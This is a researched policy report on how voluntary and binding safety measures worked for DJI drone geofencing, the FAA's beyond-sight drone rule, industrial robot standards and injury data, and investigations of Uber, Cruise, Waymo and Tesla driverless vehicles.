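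DJI makes about 70 per cent of the world's drones, so a change to its software affects more pilots than most national laws do. In 2013 it added geofencing to its drones, which kept them away from airports and other sensitive places. The drone compared its GPS position with a map of no-fly zones, warned the pilot through the app and would not enter a restricted area (Fortune, 2015). A later version was to add temporary restrictions, such as those over sports stadiums. Pilots who had permission to fly in a blocked zone had to ask DJI to unlock it.

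No law required any of this. The system stopped careless pilots before take-off, whereas a fine works only if someone catches the pilot afterwards. Determined pilots could still get around the system by modifying the software or buying another brand.

DJI removed the blocks in stages. It started in January 2024 with Britain, Belgium, France and Germany, added Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg that June, and reached the other EU countries in January 2025, according to heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones*. In the United States, DJI replaced its own map with official FAA data on 13 January 2025 and turned its no-fly zones into "enhanced warning zones", which a pilot can enter after seeing an alert (DJI, 2025).

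DJI argued that operators are legally responsible for following the rules, and that Remote ID now gives the authorities a better tool. It said it had introduced geofencing to educate pilots when drone rules were sparse. The company told The Verge that there was "no evidence of increased risk" in the EU after the change there, according to Tom's Guide's *DJI will stop restricting its drones from flying over sensitive areas*. DJI denied a political motive, although the US government was by then restricting its products.

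Brendan Schulman, a former head of policy at DJI, called the change "a remarkable shift in drone safety strategy". He expected it to matter most among pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) added that owners of DJI models under 250 grams can switch Remote ID off, so those drones can fly with neither the block nor its substitute. Even when it is on, Remote ID is a poor substitute if a pilot strays into an airport's airspace by mistake, because it helps the police find the pilot but doesn't stop the flight.

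DJI's history only partly fits the theory's prediction that a firm will withdraw a costly safeguard when a law becomes less likely. A law was adopted, but it placed the duty on pilots and did not require geofencing. DJI then had less to gain from a system that annoyed some customers, and it could end the system without anyone's approval. NHTSA, by contrast, must publish a proposal and take comments before it can delay the automatic braking rule.

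### What happened after DJI removed the blocks

The Debrief (2025) reported that American drone sightings rose from 327 in the first quarter of 2024 to 411 in the first quarter of 2025, after a rise of only 4.8 per cent the year before. Sightings then fell to 320 in the first quarter of 2026, even though the blocks had not been restored. Both changes are too large to be due to chance. Sightings for the first half of 2026 were about 10 per cent below those for the first half of 2025.

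If the removal had made a large and lasting difference, sightings should have stayed high. The early jump may owe more to public attention, since reports of mysterious drones over New Jersey were widely covered in late 2024. But the later fall could be hiding a real effect, because a federal ban on foreign-made drones may have slowed DJI's sales and the FAA was fining and suspending more pilots. The figures rule out a permanent doubling of sightings unless something else reduced them by as much, but a modest increase in the number of drones near airports remains possible.

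Wildfire data are equally unclear. *Record Drone Sightings Forced Wildfire Airspace Shutdowns Last Year* (2026) reports that the US Forest Service counted 218 drone sightings over active fires in 2025, compared with 125 in the previous seven years combined. But 184 of the 2025 sightings came from two fires near Los Angeles that began on 7 January, six days before DJI's change, and burned until the end of the month. The other 34 are still nearly twice the earlier yearly average of 18. In the best-known incident, on 9 January, a small DJI drone tore a hole in the wing of a firefighting aircraft. The blocks were still in place then, so the incident is evidence of gaps in geofencing rather than of danger from its removal.

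British data are mixed. Reports of unauthorised drones at airports almost doubled in the two years to 2025, a period that includes the removal of the blocks. Drones disrupted eight air ambulance flights in 2023, six in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to DroneXL (2026), a drone news site. The fewest disruptions were in 2024, the first year without the blocks, though the numbers are too small to conclude much from.

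Europe's staggered timetable would allow a much better test. If the blocks had been keeping drones away from airports, incursions in France and Germany should have risen during 2024 compared with countries such as Spain and Italy, where the blocks remained until January 2025. The gap should have closed after that date. Researchers would need consistent data from each country, preferably from sensors. DJI could presumably answer the question more directly from its records of how often the software refused a flight and how often pilots now ignore the warning.

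### The US rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight

A drone that delivers parcels or inspects a long pipeline has to fly where its pilot cannot see it. In the United States, such flights still require a waiver or exemption, and to get one the operator must show how the drone will detect and avoid other aircraft. The FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, on 7 August 2025. It was still not final on 3 December 2026, four days before the deadline set by Congress (Ryan 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The White House office that reviews regulations had held the final text since 10 July. A deadline set by presidential order had passed months earlier.

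The final text is not public and may differ from the proposal, which would give most of the technical detail to consensus standards in five steps:

1. The regulation states in general terms what a drone must do, for example when it loses its control link.
2. A standards body writes a detailed way of meeting the requirement, with tests and limits, and submits it to the FAA for acceptance as a means of compliance.
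3. The manufacturer tests its design against the accepted standard and files a declaration of compliance, which the FAA reviews.
4. The operator obtains permission to fly the accepted model. A permit is quicker to get but limits the operation, while a certificate allows larger operations under closer oversight.
5. The manufacturer monitors the drones in service, and the FAA can withdraw its acceptance if they prove unsafe.

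How safe drones are depends largely on the second step, because the test that goes with a general requirement determines how strict it is. The third step relies on honest and competent declarations. A false declaration that a drone can avoid a helicopter would matter far more than the false Remote ID declaration that the FAA accepted in 2023.

The evidence for this design is mainly expert opinion and precedent, rather than a measured accident rate for drones built to the proposed standards. The proposal draws partly on a 2022 advisory committee report that made more than 70 recommendations, according to the NBAA (2025), a business aviation association that supports a general rule. The precedent is light-sport aircraft, small crewed planes whose makers have declared compliance with ASTM standards since 2004, but these carry a pilot who can see and avoid other aircraft. Flights under the existing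 waivers could supply better evidence, since the FAA knows who the operators are and could require them to report their hours and incidents.

Collision avoidance is the weakest part. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) found that the FAA's planning did not adequately address how drones would communicate with other aircraft and avoid them. The proposal would also reverse a basic rule of the air by requiring crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically to give way to drones in some circumstances, though not near airports, in the busiest airspace or over the most densely populated areas. Pilots can give way only to drones they have seen, and small drones are very hard to spot from a moving cockpit. The FAA reopened comments on the right-of-way change in January 2026, and DroneXL (2026) attributes the delay to this dispute.

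## Injury data from industrial robots

The FAA's proposal for long-distance drones would leave most of the technical detail to consensus standards. That approach has been used longest for factory robots. The American standard, R15.06, dates from the 1980s. Its recent editions are based on ISO 10218, which dates from 2006. Injury records from several countries suggest that injuries per robot have fallen, but they do not show how much of the improvement came from the standards.

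### What ISO 10218 requires

ISO 10218 divides responsibility between the robot arm's maker and the integrator, the company that installs the arm for a particular job. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) is for makers and covers protection against unexpected start-up, limits on the arm's range, and three kinds of stop: an emergency stop that a person presses, a protective stop that a safety device triggers, and a normal stop.

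Some of the requirements protect people who have to stand near a live robot, for example to program it. *Industrierobotik* (Umbreit, 2021), a presentation for a German accident insurer, describes a slow manual mode in which the arm moves at no more than 250 millimetres a second. The arm moves only while the operator holds a switch in its middle position, so letting go or squeezing hard in a panic stops it. Under the 2011 edition, the safety controls normally had to keep working after any single fault, and the chance of a dangerous failure had to be less than one in a million per hour, which averages out to less than one failure in 114 years of continuous operation.

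The integrator follows ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), which starts with a risk assessment of the arm, its tool, the workpiece and the surrounding layout. The integrator identifies the hazards, judges how likely and how severe each one is, reduces them and checks the result. The usual protection is a fence with a gate that stops the robot when opened, or a light curtain that stops the robot when someone crosses it. Umbreit adds that the reset button must be somewhere with a clear view of the cell but out of reach from inside it, so that nobody restarts the robot while a colleague is inside.

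Where people and robots share a space, the integrator can use three methods. The operator can guide the arm by hand, the robot can slow or stop as a person approaches, or the robot can limit its force so that contact does not injure. The second method requires a minimum distance, which in simplified form is

S = v(t₁ + t₂) + u·t₁ + d + C

where v is the person's walking speed, t₁ the time the system takes to react, t₂ the time the robot takes to stop, u the robot's speed, d its stopping distance and C an allowance for sensor error. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres a second towards a robot moving at 1 metre a second, which reacts in 0.1 seconds and then stops in 0.4 seconds over 0.2 metres. With an allowance of 0.2 metres, the robot must start to stop when the person is 1.3 metres away.

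The international standard has no separate part for the employer who uses the robot. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the US edition of October 2025 added one on safe operation and risk assessment. Employers' other duties come from workplace law, such as OSHA's binding rule on cutting the power before maintenance.

### The 2025 revision

Nelson Shea (2025), who led the working group, writes in *Warning! Explicit Content* that the 2025 edition spells out many requirements that careful readers had to infer from the 2011 edition. The new Part 1 requires more than 20 safety functions, such as monitoring the arm's speed, while the old one required only a few. It also divides robots into two classes and prescribes a force test for the less powerful class. Both parts now cover cybersecurity, because an intruder who changes a speed limit could injure someone.

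ISO also dropped the term "collaborative robot" because safety depends on the whole application. An arm that can safely touch a person while holding a sponge is dangerous when it holds a knife. Most of ISO's separate 2016 specification on collaborative applications is now in Part 2, which grew from 72 pages to 223.

The revision of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). ISO's catalogue lists February 2022 as the due date for Part 2, which appeared in February 2025. Much of the delay was probably due to the size of the task, since about 160 experts from around the world had to agree on a text that absorbed several other documents and suited European law.

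This record weakens the argument that consensus standards adapt quickly to new technology. Nelson Shea expects the 2011 edition to be withdrawn in spring 2027, and manufacturers have until then to comply. That would be about ten years after work began, at the upper end of the six to ten years that NHTSA said a binding car standard often takes to reach all new vehicles. Installers could, however, follow the 2016 specification in the meantime.

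### Deaths and injuries in the United States

*Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identifies 41 deaths in 26 years, 34 of them involving stationary robots. Layne found them by searching a federal census of deaths at work for terms such as "robot" and "laser guided" and then reading each case. In 32 cases, the record described a robot hitting or crushing the worker while moving under its own power.

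Deaths rose only slightly, from 19 in the first 13 years to 22 in the second, while robots became far more common. Factories worldwide installed about 50,000 robots in 1993 and 400,000 in 2017. If American factories had three times as many robots in the second period as in the first, deaths per robot fell by about 61 per cent.

The number of deaths is uncertain. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* reported an earlier figure of 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015 from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal agency where Layne worked. That is about 50% more than Layne's count, over a shorter period. Different definitions of a robot may explain the gap. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots* noted that US injury records had no standard code for robots.

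Severe nonfatal injuries are more common than deaths. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in the severe injury reports that employers must send to OSHA. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, mostly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mostly leg and foot fractures.

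The largest US dataset comes from Ohio's state-run insurer, which covers about two-thirds of the state's workers. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searched its claims by keyword, and three reviewers read each of the 2,399 candidates. They confirmed 1,076 robot-related claims, of which 85 per cent involved a week or less off work. Yearly claims fell 51 per cent over the two decades, and those with at least eight days off work fell 61 per cent.

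Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have contributed to the fall. They could not test this, because they had no comparison group and could not calculate rates. In manufacturing, robot claims fell by 66 per cent, from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020. But according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the national rate of all recorded injuries in manufacturing fell by about 60 per cent over those years. Ohio also lost more than a quarter of its manufacturing jobs, and the pandemic closed car plants for weeks in 2020. The fall in robot claims is therefore roughly what one would expect from these wider changes, although the number of robots was rising.

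Maren Roush, a standards manager at the trade association that publishes R15.06, says robots have had "a much better safety record than other machinery" and credits the standards. She gave no figures in the interview (Mehta, 2025, *Updated Standard for Industrial Robots Covers Safety, Offers Clarification*). A better test would compare robots with presses and conveyors in the same plants before and after each edition of the standard.

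### Jams, repairs and programming

Most serious robot accidents happen when someone goes inside the fence to do a job. Layne found that at least 24 of the 41 deaths occurred during maintenance. The records include the specific task for 17 of these 24 deaths, and 12 of those 17 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or tracing a fault. Umbreit reports that more than three-quarters of accidents at German robot installations from 2010 to 2018 happened while someone was clearing a fault.

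Korean data probably show the same pattern as the German data, despite an apparent difference. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) covers 369 accidents that injured operators from 2009 to 2019. Of these, 43 per cent happened during maintenance, 11 per cent during installation or preparation, and 46 per cent while the robot was in operation. The accidents in operation involved abnormal tasks, such as removing an object without properly stopping the robot, which German insurers would presumably count as clearing a fault.

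These shares do not prove that maintenance has become more dangerous. If fences prevent most accidents during normal production, the rest will mostly involve people who had to go past the fence. Cutting power to the robot would prevent many of these accidents, and US law already requires it for most maintenance. But shutting down stops production, and a technician sometimes has to watch the robot move to find the fault. The slow mode and the three-position switch are designed for that situation, but they help only if the technician uses them.

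Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the 369 accidents directly to unsafe behaviour. Poor design can encourage such behaviour, for example when a machine jams every hour and takes ten minutes to restart safely. They also examined three risk assessments, which Korean law requires before work with robots starts. In two of the three workplaces, people wearing helmets, goggles and earplugs worked within two metres of a robot with no barrier. None of the assessments considered workers' training, fatigue or state of mind. Three cases from large electronics companies are too few to generalise about Korea, but they show that a company can meet a binding duty to assess risk and still leave people within the robot's reach.

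### Comparing countries

German accident insurers published the fullest national figures in DGUV's *Industrieroboter* (2015). From 2005 to 2012, between 138 and 377 accidents a year kept someone off work for more than three days. Of the 2,210 accidents in total, 59 led to an injury pension, which insurers pay for a death or for harm such as a lost limb. DGUV reports that accidents declined overall while the number of installed robots rose from 126,000 to about 162,000.

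| Data | Accidents or claims | Average a year | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Layne | 41 | 1.6 | Deaths at work |
| United States, Sanders and colleagues | 77 | 10 | Severe injuries reported to OSHA |
| Ohio, Suresh and colleagues | 1,076 | 54 | Any claim to the state insurer |
| Korea, Lee and colleagues | 369 | 34 | Accidents that injured an operator |
| Germany, DGUV | 2,210 | 276 | More than three days off work |

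Nobody can tell from these figures whether European law produces lower injury rates than American law. Germany's accident count is far higher, but it includes other automatic machines, such as transfer lines, and German insurers probably record minor injuries more completely than OSHA does. Lee and colleagues cite a finding that Korea has more than twice as many robot accidents as other rich countries, but Korea also uses more robots per factory worker than almost any other country, so its rate per robot may be ordinary. A fair comparison would need a common definition of an accident and the number of hours people work near robots, and no country appears to publish those hours.

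### Injuries that robots prevent

Accident counts leave out injuries that people avoid because a robot does the heavy lifting or welding. Suresh and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Gihleb and others, which found that exposure to robots reduced the physical intensity of German workers' jobs by 4 per cent and disability by 5 per cent. It also found that a one-standard-deviation increase in a US area's exposure to robots was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 workers.

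That reduction would far exceed the number of injuries robots are known to cause. But the American figures compare areas, not individual plants, and some of the drop may have occurred because dangerous jobs disappeared. The study also measured the effect of robots, not of safety standards. Research from developing countries, which Suresh and colleagues summarise, found that injury rates rose in the first years after industries introduced robots and fell later, as safety regulation took effect.

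### Warehouses

Warehouse robots can contribute to injuries without touching anyone. In many Amazon warehouses, robots carry shelves to a worker who stands in one place and picks items from them. The worker walks less but can pick much faster, and repeats the same reaching and lifting movements all day.

Reveal, an American investigative newsroom, reported in 2020 that Amazon warehouses with robots had about 50 per cent more serious injuries per worker than those without. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran later found in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* that severe injuries were about 40 per cent lower in Amazon's robotic warehouses, but less severe ones were 77 per cent higher. The two findings may be compatible, because Reveal counted any injury that led to time off or lighter duties as serious. Robotic warehouses also tend to handle different goods, so the robots may not explain the whole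 difference.

In Ohio's data on injuries around factory robots, strain injuries from overexertion, in tasks such as loading parts for a robot, accounted for 21 per cent of claims and 27 per cent of costs. The average overexertion claim cost about $10,100, nearly twice as much as the average claim for being struck, caught or crushed.

ISO 10218 specifies how far a person must be from a moving robot arm, but it does not limit how many items an employer may expect that person to pick in an hour. Better guarding would do little to prevent shoulder injuries caused by the pace of picking. Laws on the pace of work address these injuries more directly. Since 2022, for example, California has required warehouse employers to disclose their quotas and has banned quotas that prevent workers from taking breaks or following safety law.

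### American and European law

In the United States, R15.06 gets much of its practical force from private law. A factory can make conformity a condition of buying a robot. Workers' compensation usually prevents injured employees from suing their employer, so they may sue the robot's maker or integrator instead. A company that ignored the industry's own standard will find it harder to defend itself. Private law and the general duty clause therefore give companies good reasons to follow the standard, but mostly because of the consequences they face after an injury.

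European law applies before a robot is put into use. The maker of a robot arm signs a declaration of incorporation, which forbids anyone to put the arm into service until the finished machine meets the law. The integrator then signs a declaration of conformity for the whole cell. Both can use ISO 10218 to show that they meet the legal requirements, though following the standard does not excuse them from their other legal duties. Employers must also follow separate workplace laws.

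The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, corrected from 14 January in the original text. It applies directly in every member state, whereas each country had to write the old directive into its own law. It adds requirements for autonomous mobile machines and for protecting software against tampering. It also requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour, so manufacturers can no longer rely solely on their own assessment of these components.

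The two systems differ more when no suitable standard exists. The European Machinery Directive covers service robots as well as industrial ones, as the Austrian accident insurer AUVA (2024) explains. The maker of a new kind of robot must therefore meet the Directive's general safety requirements even if no standard covers that robot. In the United States, such a maker faces no equivalent machinery law, and an injured person's lawyer has less to cite.

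### Why the standard could work in factories

Several conditions favoured voluntary standards for factory robots. A few companies made most of the arms, and they depended on large customers such as carmakers, which employ their own safety engineers. One design could also satisfy buyers in many countries, so firms had reason to agree on part of the standard without compulsion. Fences kept most people away from the danger, and those inside the fences were adults whom the employer could train.

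Employers also have a limited financial incentive to prevent injuries, because they pay for them directly or through insurance premiums. The average robot claim in Ohio cost $7,718. For claims with at least eight days off work, the average was $47,526, so a $10,000 guard would pay for itself only if it had at least a 21 per cent chance of preventing such a claim. Six cases of permanent total disability made up almost half of all costs. Such injuries are so rare that a typical plant may never have one, and insurance spreads the cost when it does. These figures leave out lost production and lawsuits, which may worry employers more.

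Some of these conditions were never fully met. Nelson Shea warns that many companies assemble their own robot cells and wrongly believe Part 2 does not apply to them. In Ohio, 98 claims came from agency workers in manufacturing, who often have less training and know the site less well. Layne expects cheaper robots to spread to smaller businesses, which are less likely to employ a safety engineer.

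### Mobile and humanoid robots

Mobile robots work outside safety fences. They accounted for 6 per cent of the Ohio claims but 30 per cent of the severe accidents in the OSHA reports, which are more recent. The two sources measure different things, so the difference only weakly suggests that the danger is growing. The industry has responded with another consensus standard, R15.08, which covers mobile robots in industrial workplaces. Its first part appeared in 2020 and its second, on installing the robots, in 2023.

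Cutting the power with an emergency stop normally makes a robot arm bolted to the floor safe, but a humanoid robot that has to balance on two legs may fall on whoever pressed the button. ISO began work in 2025 on a standard for robots that need active control to stay upright. Until such a standard is in use, makers of these robots can borrow from ISO 10218, but they need a different design for the emergency stop, which is the most basic protection in that standard.

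Even fewer of the favourable conditions hold outside factories. Part 2 of the ISO standard does not cover service robots that the public can encounter. A shop or household is unlikely to check a robot against a technical standard, and nobody can train every child or visitor who walks past. A passer-by injured by a robot cannot claim workers' compensation from its owner and may have to sue. If makers and owners expect few such lawsuits, they will have less reason than a factory to pay for precautions.

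## Accident and defect investigations

Counts of robot injuries give a rough idea of how often people get hurt, but they seldom show why a particular safeguard failed. Investigators of a single accident or defect can often establish what went wrong, who knew about the weakness beforehand and what the company told its regulators, because they can demand documents, question staff and replay recordings. They can't tell from one case how often the same thing happens, because that also requires a measure of how much the machines are used.

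Cases are also a biased sample. Investigators tend to choose events that killed someone or reached the news, and they can't investigate accidents that a rule prevented. Any set of cases will therefore make both voluntary and binding instruments look less effective than they are. Four American cases involving driverless cars are still useful for comparing who noticed a problem, how long that took, and whether anyone could make the company fix it.

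### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car's automated driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, according to Bus & Motorcoach News, but it never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. The software labelled her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and with each new label it discarded the record of her earlier movement, which would have shown that she was crossing the road. When a collision became imminent, the software delayed braking by one second, a delay that Uber had added to prevent needless emergency stops.

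Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to catch such errors, but according to Fortune (2019), she was watching a video on a mobile device. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The unit that ran the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

The Volvo also had automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's path for the NTSB, the federal accident investigator. The factory system would have avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

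Very little law or guidance restricted any of this. In its 2017 guidance, NHTSA invited Uber to publish a safety self-assessment, but Uber had not done so. Federal law forbids manufacturers and repair businesses from disabling equipment that an FMVSS requires, but in 2018 no standard required automatic braking. Volvo had signed the braking pledge, which covered the equipment carmakers fitted but did not restrict later owners from switching it off. Arizona let companies test with a human on board without applying for permission or submitting a safety plan.

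Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. The NTSB took 20 months to publish its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which it traced to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors included insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department.

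The board asked NHTSA to require self-assessments from anyone testing an automated driving system on public roads, and to evaluate them. It asked Arizona to require an application with a safety plan and to have experts review it. The evaluation matters more than the requirement to submit. A company without a formal safety plan might have struggled to describe one, but it could also have filled the document with generalities, and only a reviewer with the power to reject it would have found the gap.

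Uber changed more than its regulators did. It told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. It published a self-assessment in November 2018, resumed testing with two people in each car, and sold its self-driving unit in 2020. NHTSA (2020) replied to the NTSB's recommendations that March but never made self-assessments compulsory, and Arizona still relies on companies' own certification. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

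### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Several binding rules applied to Cruise when one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet on 2 October 2023. The company needed California permits for driverless operation and paid rides, and it had to report serious crashes to NHTSA. Federal criminal law forbade it to mislead investigators. Its owner, General Motors, had also voluntarily published a self-assessment.

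The crash happened less than eight weeks after California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but could not stop in time. The robotaxi's software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over to the kerb, as programmed, and dragged her as it did so.

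Cruise had recordings of the dragging within hours. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its conduct, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about it before the company met regulators on 3 October. Staff planned to play the full video without commentary. In some meetings a poor internet connection interrupted the playback, and nobody described the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it saw only footage ending with the first stop and learned of the second movement from another government agency. Cruise disputed this. The department had the full video by 13 October.

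On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision.

Cruise's later fines totaled about $2.1 million, a small amount for a company in which General Motors had invested more than $10 billion. The largest was NHTSA's $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete crash reports. The utilities commission collected $112,500, and in November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The crash may therefore not have been decisive,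 but Cruise never resumed driverless rides after the suspension.

The permit was therefore far more powerful than the fines. The department could stop the cars without proving a software defect or waiting for a repair. It could also act on the company's lack of candour, which a recall can't remedy. But a permit system still depends on what the company discloses, and the department lost at least ten days because nobody at Cruise told it plainly what had happened.

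### Waymo and stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side, passing close to children getting off. NHTSA learned of this from a news report and opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that earlier incidents were likely, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

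Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the problem to a software update dated 20 August, which changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on. The feature existed before the update but had not caused this behaviour.

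No Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard applied to this behaviour, so the binding instruments were NHTSA's recall power and state traffic law, which lets police cite a vehicle that fails to stop. The school districts had cameras on their buses but no authority over Waymo.

Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case, also on 22 September, and its engineers traced the cause in October. An internal safety committee approved a fix on 30 October, and the company installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first case. Waymo acted before any recall, but NHTSA had been investigating for 13 days when the committee approved the fix, so it is hard to know how fast the company would have moved without the investigation.

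In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code* (2025), a letter dated 20 November, the Austin Independent School District's lawyers counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. In one of the five, a car drove past a bus while a pupil was still in the road. Some of the cars in those five cases may not have had the updates yet, because installation continued until 17 November.

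The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Four days later, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had stopped or planned to, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025). The agency did not order Waymo to do either. The district told Reuters that Waymo refused to stop, and another Waymo car passed a loading bus on 1 December (Carrier Management, 2025).

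Waymo filed its recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 driving systems. A manufacturer that decides its product has a safety defect must recall it, and NHTSA can order a recall if the manufacturer disagrees, so news reports that called the recall voluntary were slightly misleading. Every affected car already had the new software, so the filing did not change how the cars drove. It was useful because it gave NHTSA a formal record of the cause, the dates and the promised remedy, which the agency could use to hold the company accountable.

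#### After the fix

Cars kept passing school buses, but the best-documented case, in Austin on 12 January 2026, had a different immediate cause. An empty Waymo stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove on past the extended stop arms, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

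The recall remedy stopped the software from putting the flow of traffic ahead of waiting for a bus, but it could not correct a wrong answer from a remote assistance worker. NHTSA had seen that this part of the system might matter. In the first item of its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent a week before the recall, it asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance around school buses.

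By late January the Austin count had reached 23, according to Education Week (2026). It had risen by four in roughly six school weeks, or about 0.7 a week, compared with 1.5 a week before. The fix probably reduced the problem in Austin without ending it, though four incidents are too few to be sure. The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January and later added another Austin incident, from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

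On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall remedy works. According to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026), it covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) lists 19 incidents in Austin and six in Atlanta, but Austin had already recorded its 19 by 20 November 2025. NHTSA must therefore have received many later reports or be counting a different set of incidents.

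Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citation since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026). That is encouraging, but some violations do not lead to citations, including the first case in Waymo's own recall report.

#### Whether human drivers are the right comparison

Waymo's main defence is that human drivers also illegally pass school buses. The company said its November update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In January it added that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week and that none of the Austin incidents involved a collision (Carrier Management (2026)). The NTSB's account of 12 January gives some support to the main defence, since five other vehicles passed the same bus,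 four of them before the Waymo did.

A district official named Pickford told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning". After a robotaxi gets a ticket, every car in the fleet can repeat the violation until engineers alter the software.

If Waymo's cars do in fact pass stopped school buses less often than human drivers do, taking them off the road at school hours could put more children at risk. That would be a reason to keep the service running, but it would do little to justify tolerating a known fault that the company can correct across its fleet in under two weeks.

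### Zoox, Tesla and cars without pedals

Zoox and Tesla both built robotaxis without a steering wheel or pedals, but took different legal approaches to getting them onto public roads. This case, which was not prompted by a crash, concerns whether the cars may lawfully operate there, since several federal standards assume that a driver is operating the controls.

Zoox at first declared that its vehicle met all the standards. NHTSA opened an investigation into that claim and closed it in August 2025, when Zoox accepted a demonstration exemption and agreed to remove or cover its statements of compliance. Zoox gave free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco under that exemption, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine. It needed a commercial exemption to charge for rides, and received one in July 2026.

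A company taking the commercial route must apply and show that it meets one of four statutory grounds, for example that its vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. NHTSA must publish the application, take comments and explain its decision.

Tesla did not request an exemption for its two-seat Cybercab. It certified the car as compliant with every applicable standard and began carrying passengers in Austin on 3 September 2026, with dozens of cars on the streets, according to NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026). NHTSA opened an audit query the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at about 1,000 and identifies the central issue as how far the certification depended on Tesla deciding that certain standards did not apply to the car.

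A week later the agency ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that one request concerns the brake standard, which requires a foot control to operate the brakes, and another concerns whether Tesla fitted temporary controls to certify the car. If it did, removing them might break the rule against disabling required equipment. That rule did not apply in Tempe because the Volvo's automatic braking was optional.

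Tesla asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA moved the deadline from 30 September to 30 October. Tesla answered, but the public version contains a single sentence declaring the entire file confidential, so outsiders can't read what Tesla told NHTSA. The agency had not announced any findings by early November.

If NHTSA decides that the Cybercab does not comply, Tesla will have to recall it or persuade the agency that the noncompliance has no bearing on safety. A software update would not fix the lack of a brake pedal. NHTSA may not want to insist on a pedal, since it told Reason that it plans to remove the requirement for manual brake pedals in automated vehicles. A change to the standard would normally apply only to cars built afterwards, so those already in Austin would still not comply. The settlement with Zoox, in which the company dropped its claim of compliance and accepted an exemption,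 is an obvious model for resolving this.

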